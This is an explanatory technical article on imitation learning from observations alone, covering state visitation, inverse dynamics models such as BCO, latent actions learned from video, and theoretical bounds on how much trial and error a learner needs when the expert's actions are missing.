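# Learning from observations without expert actions: the search for missing actions and how rankings can guide it

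## What does a learner have when it sees only the expert's observations?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of an expert performing it. The expert can be a person, a robot or another program. In the classic form, the records show the situation the expert was in at each moment and the action the expert took. In learning from observations, the records show only the sequence of situations, and the learner must find out, by acting itself, how to bring the same situations about.

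Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, trace the problem to robotics work of the early 2000s, when researchers put sensors on a person's body and had a humanoid robot mimic the recorded movements. Better image recognition has since made ordinary video a possible source of demonstrations. The same setting goes by several names, including imitation from observation, state-only imitation, imitation learning from observation alone, and "implicit imitation", the term Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) prefer in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

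### One trajectory, written twice

A grid of four cells can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses the example of a rabbit in a grid with cells A and B in the bottom row and C and D in the top row. Cell D contains a carrot, and cell C contains a hazard.

The rabbit's cell is the *state*, a description of the situation at one moment. What the rabbit does there, such as moving north, is the *action*. The step from one state to the next is a *transition*, and chance may have a hand in it: the environment has some probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence that results from one attempt at the task. A rabbit that knows its way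 to the carrot produces this one:

$$A \xrightarrow{\ \text{east}\ } B \xrightarrow{\ \text{north}\ } D$$

Without the actions, the same trajectory is just

$$A,\quad B,\quad D.$$

A learner from observations gets only this second line.

In many problems the environment also gives a *reward* after each action, a number for how desirable the outcome was. Here it is 10 for reaching the carrot, −100 for the hazard and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory, with each one usually multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rabbit above has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Santana's own rabbit moves at random and goes on from the carrot into the hazard, so its return is 9 − 0.81 × 100 = −72.

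The last term, *state visitation*, matters most for what follows. It is how often a policy visits each state, written as a probability distribution. Over $T$ time steps,

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s).$$

For the short trip to the carrot, A, B and D each get one third and C gets zero. (Some authors give early steps more weight than late ones, but the idea is the same.) Counting pairs of successive states in the same way gives (A, B) and (B, D) one half each.

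Counting how often an agent visits each state can fail to distinguish different behaviors. If the rabbit runs laps of the grid, from A to B to D to C and back to A, in the long run it spends a quarter of its time in each cell. So does a rabbit that runs laps in the opposite direction. Torabi and colleagues raise this difficulty in their survey, using two agents on a ring. Counting pairs of consecutive states distinguishes the two rabbits, because only the first goes from A to B.

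### Copying actions when there are actions to copy

In learning from demonstrations, the learner sees both the expert's states and actions. Researchers often collect this data by teleoperation, where a person drives the robot with a joystick or keyboard while the software records each state with the command the person gave in that state.

The simplest thing to do with these pairs is *behaviour cloning*. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Training looks for the policy that minimises

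$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

a penalty that grows when the policy gives a low probability to the action the expert took. For the rabbit, the data contain the pair (B, north), so training pushes up the probability of going north from B. The learner never has to set foot in the grid while it trains.

However, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from Observation*, a cloned policy that makes one mistake can land in a state that no demonstration covers. It has no basis for choosing well there, so it drifts further from the expert. More demonstrations help, but they are expensive to collect.

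Behaviour cloning cannot be used with observations alone, because the penalty above contains $a$ and the data does not. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, say that such approaches "by definition cannot work" here. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what the expert was trying to achieve and then trains a policy to achieve it, also fails in its standard form. It needs the expert's average cost over state-action pairs, and Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, point out that this average cannot be computed without the actions. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) proposes guessing the missing actions and cloning the guesses, but often there is no single right guess.

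### What the learner still has

The learner has a body of its own, or a simulator of one. It can try an action, see which state comes next, and store the result as a triple $(s, a, s')$. It usually does not know the transition probabilities in advance, but it can sample transitions this way until it runs out of trials. It does not know which of its actions lead to the states in the expert's record, so it has to find out by trial and error.

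Sometimes the learner cannot practise at all. Burnwal and colleagues describe an offline version of the problem, in which engineers give the learner the expert's states and state-action trajectories that its own body produced earlier. Those trajectories may have nothing to do with the task, but they are useful because they show what the learner's actions do.

The learner receives no reward in either version, unlike in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent improves its policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. A reinforcement learner that reaches cell D by chance gets 10 points, which is evidence that it did something right. A learner from observations gets no points there and can only detect that D is also in the expert's record. In a hybrid setting, reinforcement learning from demonstrations, the agent has both expert data and the environment's reward. *A Ranking Game for Imitation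 Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this setting from the two kinds of imitation.

So the learner has to use the expert's record in place of a reward. Nobody then has to write a reward down, which can be very hard for a complicated task, but the record covers only the states the expert visited.

### Where the actions go missing

Video of people is the obvious case. A film of someone folding a shirt shows where the hands go but contains no motor commands, and certainly none that would suit a robot. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) describes robot trajectories with action labels as expensive to collect and videos of people as abundant. Companies are now producing more of these videos. Hadid and Khandekar (2026), in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, report on factory workers in India whose employers ask them to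 wear cameras and film how they do their jobs. There is some evidence that such footage helps. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trained a model to predict future visual states from first-person human video without action labels, alongside ordinary action prediction. Performance improved on robot tasks unlike those in training, and improved further with more video.

Even recorded actions can be useless to a learner whose body differs from the expert's. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a slow robot that imitates a fast one but cannot use its commands. The difference can also be subtle, since two robots of the same make behave differently if one has a low battery, a heavier load or a slipperier floor. When the bodies differ greatly, as when a wheeled robot learns a route from a legged one or from a person, the learner must also translate the states from one body to the other.

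These variants change what the learner can sensibly aim for. If it has the same body as the expert, it can try to reproduce the expert's transitions exactly. If its dynamics differ, some of those transitions may be impossible for it (the slow robot cannot travel as far in one time step). Many algorithms then match only the states, which cannot distinguish between the rabbits running laps in opposite directions. Burnwal and colleagues note that the learner could instead work out which of the expert's transitions it can manage and match only those.

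First-person data shows the world from the learner's own viewpoint, but a camera across the room produces frames that look very different from what the learner sees. A video frame also omits part of the state, because a still image does not show how fast things are moving or how hard a hand is gripping. Theoretical work mostly assumes that the learner sees complete states, and that these mean the same thing for the learner as for the expert.

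Logs are a less visible source. Many machines record where they were and not what their controllers told them to do.

*Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark for a realistic version of the problem. It contains 2,000 demonstrations, filmed from four camera angles, of six people doing ten tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer or stacking three cups. The learner is a robot arm with seven joints, so its body is very different from the expert's. It has a simulated copy of the table to act in and a stock of robot trajectories that a motion planner generated there. In the tests without clutter on the table, the best methods closed the drawer in 98 to 100% of trials, but the best success rate on cup stacking was 11.7%. Because these methods had the stored robot data as well as the videos, the results do not measure what a learner could do from observations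 and practice alone. They do show that long or fiddly tasks remain hard even with the extra data.

### What no amount of watching can recover

The learner can find out some of what it lacks by practising, for instance that moving north from B leads to D. It can never find out other things, however many recordings it has and however long it practises.

Suppose the rabbit can walk or hop from B, and either action always takes it to D. One expert dislikes walking, so a walk has cost 1 and a hop has cost 0, and it always hops. Another expert has the opposite costs and always walks. Both leave the same record: A, B, D. A learner trained on that record must therefore end up with the same policy in both cases. Let $p$ be the probability that this policy hops. The learner's average cost is $1 - p$ higher than the expert's under the first expert's costs, and $p$ higher under the second's. These differences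 add up to 1, so the learner does worse than at least one of the experts by at least one half. Practice in the environment cannot help, because the learner never observes these costs.

Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) note in a footnote to *MobILE* that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot learn to minimise a cost that depends on actions. They adopt the field's standard remedy, which is to let the cost depend on the state, $c(s)$, or on a pair of successive states, $c(s, s')$, but not on the action. Walking and hopping then have the same cost by definition, so the learner may do either.

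The restriction buys something valuable. If the cost depends only on the state, a policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps is

$$T\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,c(s),$$

and the policy enters this formula only through its state visitation. A learner that visits states exactly as often as the expert does will therefore match the expert's cost, without ever knowing what $c$ is. The same holds for pairs of states when the cost depends on pairs. Several different policies can share one visitation distribution, as Torabi and colleagues acknowledge, and they are content with any of them. For them the aim is to have the same effect on the environment, and copying the expert's exact actions is beside the point.

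How much a learner loses by seeing only observations depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the rabbit's remaining energy, a hop no longer looks like a walk, provided hopping is more tiring. If the state leaves out something that matters, the records become ambiguous in ways that hurt learning. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a robot experiment in *Beyond State-as-Action*. When a person steers a robot arm to push a plug into a socket, the arm almost stops on contact while the person keeps commanding it forward, so the push appears in the commands but barely in the measured joint positions. Li and colleagues trained policies on the same recordings, using either the commands or the measured positions as the actions to copy. Both versions lined up the cable in 77.1% of 35 trials, but the version trained on commands completed the insertion in 60.0% of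 trials, against 25.7% for the version trained on positions. On a package-transfer task, where nothing resists the arm for long, both succeeded in 80.0% of trials.

The missing push differs from the rabbit's missing preference because a learner can make up for it by trial and error. Li and colleagues trained their policies only on recordings, but a learner that could practise might discover that pushing harder seats the plug, since it can recognise a seated plug from the expert's record. Most research on learning from observations tries to reduce the amount of trial and error needed.

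Sikchi and colleagues argue that adding rankings of imperfect trajectories to the expert's observations can reduce the exploration a learner needs because the expert's actions are missing. A *ranking* states that one behaviour is better than another, even if neither is expert.

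## Why can't the learner simply work out the missing actions?

While practising, a learner stores triples that include its own actions. With enough of these triples, it can learn to infer an action from the states before and after it. It could then infer the missing actions in the expert's record and learn as if from demonstrations. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (BCO) guesses the expert's actions this way. The method works well on some tasks, but on others it infers the wrong actions, and more practice does not always correct them.

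### How BCO fills in the actions

1. The learner acts at random for a fixed number of steps.
2. It stores each step as a triple $(s, a, s')$.
3. It fits an *inverse dynamics model* to the triples. This model takes $s$ and $s'$ and gives the probability that each action led from one to the other. Fitting means choosing the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the sum of $\log p_\theta(a \mid s, s')$ over the stored triples.
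4. It applies the model to each pair of successive states in the expert's record and takes the most probable action as the label.
5. It clones the labelled record, as if the expert had supplied the actions.
6. If it may go on practising, it acts with the cloned policy for a while, adds the new triples to its store and returns to step 3.

For the rabbit, practice soon produces the triple (B, north, D). The model therefore labels the expert's step from B to D "north", and the clone learns to go north from B.

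The first three steps need no demonstration, so a robot can do them in advance. The same inverse model can also serve several tasks if its input describes only the robot's body. In one test, an arm had to touch a target that moved between attempts, and the model received the state of the arm but not the position of the target. Random practice ranged from 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart to 500,000 for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Repeating the loop can require far more practice. With 20 expert trajectories and the setting that allowed the most extra practice of the three tested, Ant took a further 9.7 million steps on average.

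### One transition, two possible causes

Suppose the learner has two actions in state $s$. Action $a$ leads to $s'$ with probability 0.9, and action $b$ leads there with probability 0.3. Otherwise, each leads to another state, $s''$. If the expert's record shows a step from $s$ to $s'$, the learner can't be certain which action the expert took, because either could have led there.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any policy $\pi$:

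$$P(a \mid s, s') = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{\bar a} P(s' \mid s, \bar a)\,\pi(\bar a \mid s)}.$$

So it matters how easily each action produces the step, and also how often the policy chooses that action. A learner practising at random chooses $a$ and $b$ equally often, and its data give $a$ a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75.$$

But if the expert chooses $b$ nine times in ten, the right figure is

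$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25.$$

The 75% is correct for the learner's practice but wrong for the expert. To correct it, the learner would need to know how often the expert chooses $b$, which is what it is trying to learn. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* that the learner cannot get the best inverse model until it has the best policy, and that BCO therefore has no theoretical guarantee.

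The wrong labels change where the learner goes. The expert moves from $s$ to $s'$ 36% of the time. BCO labels all of those steps $a$, and labels all the steps to $s''$ with $b$, their likelier cause. The clone therefore chooses $a$ 36% of the time instead of the expert's 10%, and reaches $s'$ about 52% of the time instead of 36%. Repeating the loop does not help here, because $a$ is still the likelier cause of a step to $s'$ in the clone's own practice (63%), so the labels and the clone stay the same.

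A learner could do better by keeping the probability of each action, instead of only the most likely label, and refitting its model each time to only its newest practice data. Its share of $a$ would then fall from 50% to 35%, then to 27%, and on towards the correct 10%. This works only because $a$ and $b$ produce different mixtures of $s'$ and $s''$. The rabbit's walk and hop from B both always lead to D, so the expert's record can't be used to tell them apart.

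The ambiguity disappears when no two actions lead from the same state to the same next state. Such dynamics are called *injective*. Only one term in the sum above is then greater than zero, so the inverse model gives that action a probability of 1 whichever policy produced the data. Kidambi and colleagues note that a deterministic environment is not enough to guarantee this. The walk and the hop are ambiguous even though neither involves chance. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand with redundant joints, where countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose. Kidambi and colleagues avoid the problem by learning a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and is well defined in any environment.

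### Practice in the wrong places

Even when only one action could have produced each transition, an inverse model needs training data that resemble the expert's transitions. Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues argue in *Explorative Imitation Learning* (2024) that random transitions can differ so much from the expert's that a model trained on them generalises poorly to the expert's. An Ant that moves its legs at random produces few examples of running. To collect more, it would have to run, but it needs the action labels to learn how. Reaching states like the expert's is therefore already an exploration problem.

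CILO changes BCO in two main ways. It samples actions at random around the predicted one, more widely while the predictions are poor. It also trains a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's attempts from the expert's, and adds an attempt to the inverse model's data only if the discriminator classifies it as the expert's. With ten expert trajectories, CILO scored 6,091 on Ant, compared with 5,545 for the expert and 1,529 for BCO. This comparison doesn't show how much the exploration contributed, because CILO used both changes. With a single expert trajectory, CILO's score fell to 1,003.

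Sometimes the learner cannot make the expert's movement at all, and an inverse model will still propose an action for it. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, added a check for this to BCO. Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks with a hand-mounted gripper, which gave a record of its movements but no robot commands. For each step, the inverse model proposes a command and a forward model predicts the pose $\hat p$ that the robot would reach with it. The check compares this with the demonstrated pose $p$, scoring each of six coordinates as

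$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\hat p - p|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how strict the check is. The average is close to 1 if the robot can follow the movement and close to 0 if it cannot. Depending on their group, participants felt the gripper vibrate when the score was low, saw the weak parts of the movement on a screen afterwards, or both. The software also left low-scoring steps out of training.

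With both kinds of feedback, the robot inserted a peg in 90% of trials and traced circles successfully in 88%. Plain BCO, using demonstrations given without feedback, achieved 0% and 26.7%. Most of the improvement seems to come from people moving differently, because when Takahashi and colleagues kept the feedback but turned off the filtering, both tasks still reached 88%. Filtering mattered more with half the data, where it raised success from 32% to 76% on the peg and from 36% to 64% on the circles. Every participant gave the demonstrations without feedback first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The two models also needed separate data, which the robot produced by following random paths around its workspace. Takahashi and colleagues call the burden of collecting this data a key practical challenge.

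### How far apart are the two settings?

A learner can skip the labelling and try to match the expert's pairs of successive states directly. Does it still lose something by not seeing the actions? Yang and colleagues derived an exact expression for the loss. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q)$, the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Write $d^\pi$ and $d^E$ for how often the learner and the expert produce each pair, and $P^\pi$ and $P^E$ for the inverse models that are correct for each of them. If both act in the same environment,

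$$D\big(d^\pi(s,a)\,\|\,d^E(s,a)\big) = D\big(d^\pi(s,s')\,\|\,d^E(s,s')\big) + D\big(P^\pi(a \mid s,s')\,\|\,P^E(a \mid s,s')\big).$$

The proof factors the probability of a triple $(s, a, s')$ in two ways. The first is $d(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$. The environment determines $P(s' \mid s,a)$, so this factor is the same for learner and expert and cancels in the ratio, leaving the left side of the equation. The second is $d(s,s')\,P(a \mid s,s')$, which gives the sum on the right.

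Yang and colleagues call the last term *inverse dynamics disagreement*. A learner from demonstrations can reduce the whole left side, but a learner from observations can measure only the first term on the right. It may bring that term to zero while the disagreement remains, as happens when a rabbit walks from B but the expert always hops.

The test used a grid where each of the four moves came in 1, 2, 4 or 11 interchangeable versions. Reaching the target earned 100 points. Each step subtracted 1 point with the original version of a move and 5 points with any other. The test compared generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) with GAIfO. GAIL trains a discriminator to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner when its pairs are classified as the expert's. GAIfO does the same with pairs of states. For comparison, the last row of the table gives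 the calculated score for walking the same path of about 14 steps while choosing among the versions at random.

| Versions of each move | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL (sees expert actions) | 86.0 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| GAIfO (sees states only) | 86.8 | 55.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |
| Same path, random version | 86 | 58 | 44 | 35 |

GAIfO's scores are close to those in the last row. It may well have followed the expert's path every time and lost points only because of a preference that no observer could have seen. The experiment illustrates the equation, but we can learn little from it about tasks where the cost depends only on the states.

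Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that for many robots the disagreement is close to zero anyway. They start from the standard equation of motion for a robot with no randomness,

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + G(q) = u,$$

where $q$ lists the joint positions, $\dot q$ their velocities and $\ddot q$ their accelerations. $M$ describes the robot's inertia, the terms with $C$ and $G$ account for rotation and gravity, and $u$ is the set of forces or torques that the motors apply. Suppose the state contains $q$ and $\dot q$, and the action is $u$. Over a short time step $\Delta t$ the acceleration is roughly constant, so the change in velocity between two recorded states, divided by $\Delta t$, gives $\ddot q$. Everything on the left is then fixed, and so is $u$. Each transition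 has, very nearly, one action.

This requirement is the same as injective dynamics, although Cheng and colleagues present it as weaker. Yang and colleagues also require only that each transition have a unique action. Cheng and colleagues add an argument that an ordinary class of robots meets this requirement.

Both teams ran GAIL and GAIfO on some of the same simulated robots, Hopper (one leg) and HalfCheetah (two legs), with very different results.

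| Robot and team | Expert | GAIL | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Yang and colleagues | 3,646 | 3,250 | 1,021 |
| Hopper, Cheng and colleagues | 3,492 | 3,230 | 3,252 |
| HalfCheetah, Yang and colleagues | 5,989 | 6,279 | 3,955 |
| HalfCheetah, Cheng and colleagues | 4,993 | 3,270 | 3,382 |

Missing information is a poor explanation for GAIfO's failure on Hopper in the first paper, because the simulator's laws of motion were the same in both papers. Cheng and colleagues blame the training procedure. When they stopped rescaling the inputs to the networks, both methods got much worse, and a large gap opened between them on a two-legged walking robot. They found no gap on a simulated humanoid with 17 action dimensions. Their HalfCheetah result is weaker support, because both methods reached only about two thirds of the expert's score. They did not test Ant, where Yang and colleagues found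 the largest gap (5,509 for GAIL and −1,415 for GAIfO).

The equivalence depends on assumptions that may not hold for a particular robot. The learner must have the same body as the expert, and the record must include velocities, which a single video frame does not. If the state describes only the position of the hand, different joint torques can again produce the same transition. The equation also has no term for contact, so light and hard pushes on the plug in Li and colleagues' experiment could leave nearly the same record. Because the calculation divides a difference in velocities by $\Delta t$, the short time steps that the proof needs also magnify any measurement error in the velocities.

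Cheng and colleagues extend the result to environments with a little randomness, provided that each action leads to a state close to its usual outcome and that the policies are smooth. The extension does not cover the example with 0.9 and 0.3, because the same action there can randomly lead to either of two quite different states.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the two learners' objectives. Cheng and colleagues themselves write that exploration is harder without the expert's actions, and that a learner that has only observations is more likely to settle on a poor policy.

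### Recovering actions from video

Video adds a difficulty because most of what changes between two frames may have nothing to do with the action. Recent work mainly learns *latent actions*, codes that stand for whatever turned one frame into the next. *RepWAM* (2026) traces this work from Genie, which used latent actions to control generated video, through LAPO, which used them to learn policies, to LAPA, which applied them to robot manipulation.

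LAPO, short for latent action policy learning, has three stages. First, an inverse model compresses each pair of frames into a code, and a forward model tries to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and the code. Training both together needs no action labels. Second, a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame. Third, because a motor can't execute these codes, LAPO maps them to real actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) describes how this mapping still requires a data set with real action labels, though a much smaller one than the video collection.

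The first stage is the weak point, because a code that helps to reconstruct the next frame can describe a moving camera or a passing car just as well as an action. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a linear version of these models and connected it to principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. The code can therefore capture large background movements and miss small actions. Random outcomes cause a similar problem even when nothing moves in the background. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the code has to distinguish $s'$ from $s''$ so that the forward model can reconstruct the next state, and it therefore records the outcome instead of the chosen action.

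*Motus* (2025) lists several remedies that researchers have tried: using smaller codes, reconstructing object keypoints or other features instead of raw pixels, and adding a few action labels during the first stage to direct the model towards the robot. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), more video alone does not solve the problem, and accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a code is useful for control.

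*Segment to Focus* (2026) reports how many action labels these methods need. Its method, MaskLAM, uses image segmentation to keep distracting movement out of what the model has to reconstruct. On one benchmark with visual distractors, MaskLAM came close to its best performance with 2,000 action labels, while LAPO needed nearly a hundred times as many to match it. On a second benchmark, LAPO never learned a useful policy, however many labels it had. The number of labels needed therefore depends heavily on how well the codes exclude distracting movement. When labels were plentiful, a method that used them while learning its codes overtook MaskLAM.

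Other small label counts are also easy to misread. *OneLA* (2026) used between 607 and 2,342 labelled pairs of frames per data set, across games, driving and robots, to test whether real actions could be read from its codes. Most of those labels are coarse, such as which key a player pressed or which way a car moved, and reading them from the codes is easier than controlling a robot. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) reports a setting in which the policy was trained on 10% of the robot demonstrations, with their actions. The latent-action model had already been trained on the videos from the full training set and on more than 12,000 hours of video of people handling things.

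In WALA the labels come from robot demonstrations, so someone has already supplied expert actions for part of the problem. A learner with only the expert's observations has to produce its own labels by acting. Burnwal and colleagues describe an earlier method, ILPO, that does this. It learns a policy over a fixed set of latent actions from the expert's states, then matches those latent actions to real ones by interacting a few times with the environment. They doubt that a fixed set is enough for large or continuous action spaces. A learner like this needs 2,000 steps of practice to get 2,000 labels, and those steps are useful only if they include movements like the expert's.

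## How much trial and error do the missing actions cost?

Several teams have tried to prove how much trial and error a learner needs when it sees only the expert's states. They compare it with a reinforcement learner and with a learner whose demonstrations include the expert's actions. In these proofs the cost function depends only on the state, so the learner only has to find out what its actions do.

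### One route among 512

Sun and colleagues compare learning from observations with reinforcement learning in a maze shaped like a binary tree. The learner starts at the root and goes left or right at each level until it reaches an end point, or leaf. Each route leads to a different leaf. A tree with ten levels has 1,023 states, and the learner makes nine choices to reach one of the 512 leaves. Only the leaves have a cost, which varies at random from visit to visit around a different average for each leaf. The expert always goes to the leaf with the lowest average cost.

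A reinforcement learner gets no feedback until it reaches a leaf, and what it finds there gives it no information about the other leaves. It is like a gambler in front of 512 slot machines who wants to find the best one. Sun and colleagues use an earlier result about this gambler. Suppose the best of $K$ machines is better than all the others by $\epsilon$. Whatever method the gambler uses, there is a set of machines on which it picks the wrong one at least a third of the time, unless the gambler has played at least

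$$\frac{K}{72\,\epsilon^2}$$

times. With 512 leaves and an advantage of 0.1, that is about 711 trials. Each extra level doubles the number, so a tree with twenty levels needs about 728,000.

If the learner also has the ten states from one run by the expert, it can go left at the root and check whether it has reached the expert's second state. If it has, it continues from there. If it hasn't, the expert must have gone right, so the learner starts again and goes right. Repeating this check at each level leads to at most nine wrong turns, and four or five on average if the expert's route is random. The procedure in Sun and colleagues' proof is a little less efficient because it tries both directions at every level, which takes 18 trials for ten levels and 38 for twenty. A learner that also had the expert's actions would make no wrong turns.

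The search is shorter because the record includes the states along the way. If it showed only the final leaf, a learner that did not know the layout of the tree might try 511 other leaves first. If it showed every third state after the root, the learner would have three stretches to solve, each with eight possible routes, and could go wrong up to 21 times. Gaps in the expert's record therefore make the search longer, but it is still much shorter than with the final leaf alone.

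With more actions, each step takes longer to solve. If every state had 1,000 actions leading to 1,000 different states, the learner could make up to 999 wrong moves at each of the nine steps, or 8,991 in total. The reinforcement learner's tree would have $1{,}000^9 = 10^{27}$ leaves. Watching the expert lets the learner solve the steps one at a time, so the numbers of possible actions add up instead of multiplying.

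Sun and colleagues designed these trees for the proof, as is usual for such results. Most tasks are easier for a reinforcement learner, because some reward comes earlier or because similar routes end in similar places. The trees are also unusually easy for a learner from observations, because the moves are deterministic and one attempt is enough to find out where an action leads.

### One noisy choice among many

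Kidambi and colleagues study a problem with one choice and very noisy outcomes. The learner starts in a fixed state and picks one of $A$ actions. Action $i$ leads to a state that is a number drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and variance 1. Higher numbers are better, and the expert always takes the action with the highest mean.

A learner with an unlimited record of the states the expert reached can average them to get the highest mean exactly, but it still does not know which action has that mean. It is like a gambler who knows the average payout of the best slot machine but still has to find that machine.

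Without noise, each action would always lead to the same number, and the learner would know the right one after at most $A - 1$ wrong tries. With noise, a single try shows very little. If the best action has a mean of 0.1 and the others have a mean of 0, a result of 0.7 could easily have come from any of them. The average of $n$ tries of an action is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner needs around 100 tries of each action before a difference of 0.1 begins to stand out.

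The proof turns this into a bound on *regret*, the total performance lost compared with the expert over all $T$ trials.

1. Take $A$ versions of the problem. In version $i$, action $i$ has mean $\Delta$ and every other action has mean 0. The expert's record looks the same in every version, so the learner cannot use it to tell them apart.
2. Compare each version with a blank one, where every action has mean 0. In the blank version the learner tries each action $T/A$ times on average. To notice that action $i$ is better, it would have to try that action about $1/\Delta^2$ times.
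3. Set $\Delta = \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{A/T}$. Then $1/\Delta^2$ is $16T/A$, sixteen times as many tries as the average action gets.
4. In at least one version, the learner therefore takes the good action too rarely, and its regret is at least $\tfrac{1}{16}\sqrt{AT}$.

With 1,000 actions and 100,000 trials, $\Delta$ is 0.025 and the regret is at least 625. Each wrong choice adds 0.025 to the regret, so the learner chooses wrongly at least 25,000 times. The bound has the right dependence on $A$ and $T$, since the guarantee for Kidambi and colleagues' method, MobILE, grows with them in the same way.

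An ordinary gambler, who does not know what the best machine pays, faces a bound of the same order, $\sqrt{AT}$. So in the worst case, even unlimited observations of the expert do not increase the rate at which the learner improves. Giving the learner the true reward would not help either, because the ordinary gambler already gets the reward after every play. A ranking that only compares states contains no more information than the true reward for those states, so it cannot lower this bound.

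| What the learner has | Tree with ten levels | One noisy choice among $A$ actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, no expert | about 711 trials or more, for an advantage of 0.1 | regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Expert's states | at most 9 wrong turns | regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Expert's states and actions | no trials | no trials |

In the tree, the expert's states remove nearly all of the search because they show the learner where to go next. They remove none of it in the noisy choice, because a single choice has no route to find and the learner can identify the action only by trying.

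### What is exponential about the gap?

Kidambi and colleagues describe the difference between learning from observations and learning from demonstrations as an "exponential gap". They compare their bound with a known guarantee for behaviour cloning. With $N$ expert samples in a problem with $S$ states and $H$ steps, a cloned policy falls short of the expert by at most about

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{S \ln A}{N}}.$$

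The logarithm appears because cloning amounts to choosing one policy from a list of candidates, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. There are $A^S$ ways to assign one action to each state, so this logarithm is $S \ln A$.

Going from 1,000 actions to a million raises $\ln A$ from about 6.9 to about 13.8, so cloning needs twice as many expert samples for the same guarantee. A learner from observations needs a thousand times as many trials to keep the same average regret per trial, because $\sqrt{AT}/T$ stays the same only if $T$ grows in proportion to $A$. The gap is exponential because the number of trials scales with $A$ and the number of expert samples with $\ln A$.

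The theorem shows a gap that depends on the number of actions, not on the length of the task, and its proof uses only one decision. In the binary tree, which has two actions per state, the missing actions cause at most nine wrong turns, and each extra level raises that maximum by one. The exponential growth with depth in Sun and colleagues' result is in the reinforcement learner's trial and error.

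The comparison also mixes two units, since $N$ counts samples from the expert and $T$ counts the learner's own trials. Which learner is better off depends on how hard each is to obtain. If a demonstration takes an hour of a person's time and a simulated trial takes a millisecond, a thousand trials are much easier to obtain than seven demonstrations. On a real robot that breaks when it falls, the opposite may be true.

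Cloning can also require many demonstrations. Its formula contains the number of states as well as $\ln A$, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives an example that shows why the number of states can matter. The problem has many separate parts, each with its own start state. A hidden coin flip has decided which action leads to the good outcome there, and the other parts give no information about it. If a part's start state is missing from the learner's data, the learner can only guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. With 1,000 equally likely parts and 500 demonstrations, about 61% of the parts are missing from the data, so the learner fails in about 30% of its attempts, even though it sees every action the expert takes.

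For their experiments, Sun and colleagues divided each dimension of the action into five values. For a robot arm with seven joints, this would make $A$ equal to $5^7$, or 78,125 different commands, while its logarithm would be only 11.3. $A$ grows exponentially with the number of joints, so the gap between $A$ and its logarithm looks alarming for complicated robots.

However, the bound assumes that trying one action gives no information about the others. On a real arm, a slightly stronger torque usually has a slightly larger effect. Actions can also have similar effects in different states. A rabbit that has learnt that "north" moves it up a row in one cell can expect the same in the next, and a learner that could see that "left" led to the left branch everywhere in a tree would soon stop making wrong turns. When a few features describe the dynamics, Kidambi and colleagues' guarantee depends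 on the number of features instead of $A$. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of what a particular robot needs, and 78,125 is probably far too pessimistic.

### The expert's record may have to be longer too

Kidambi and colleagues give the learner unlimited expert data and count its trials. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, also ask the reverse question of how much expert data the learner needs if it can practise without limit.

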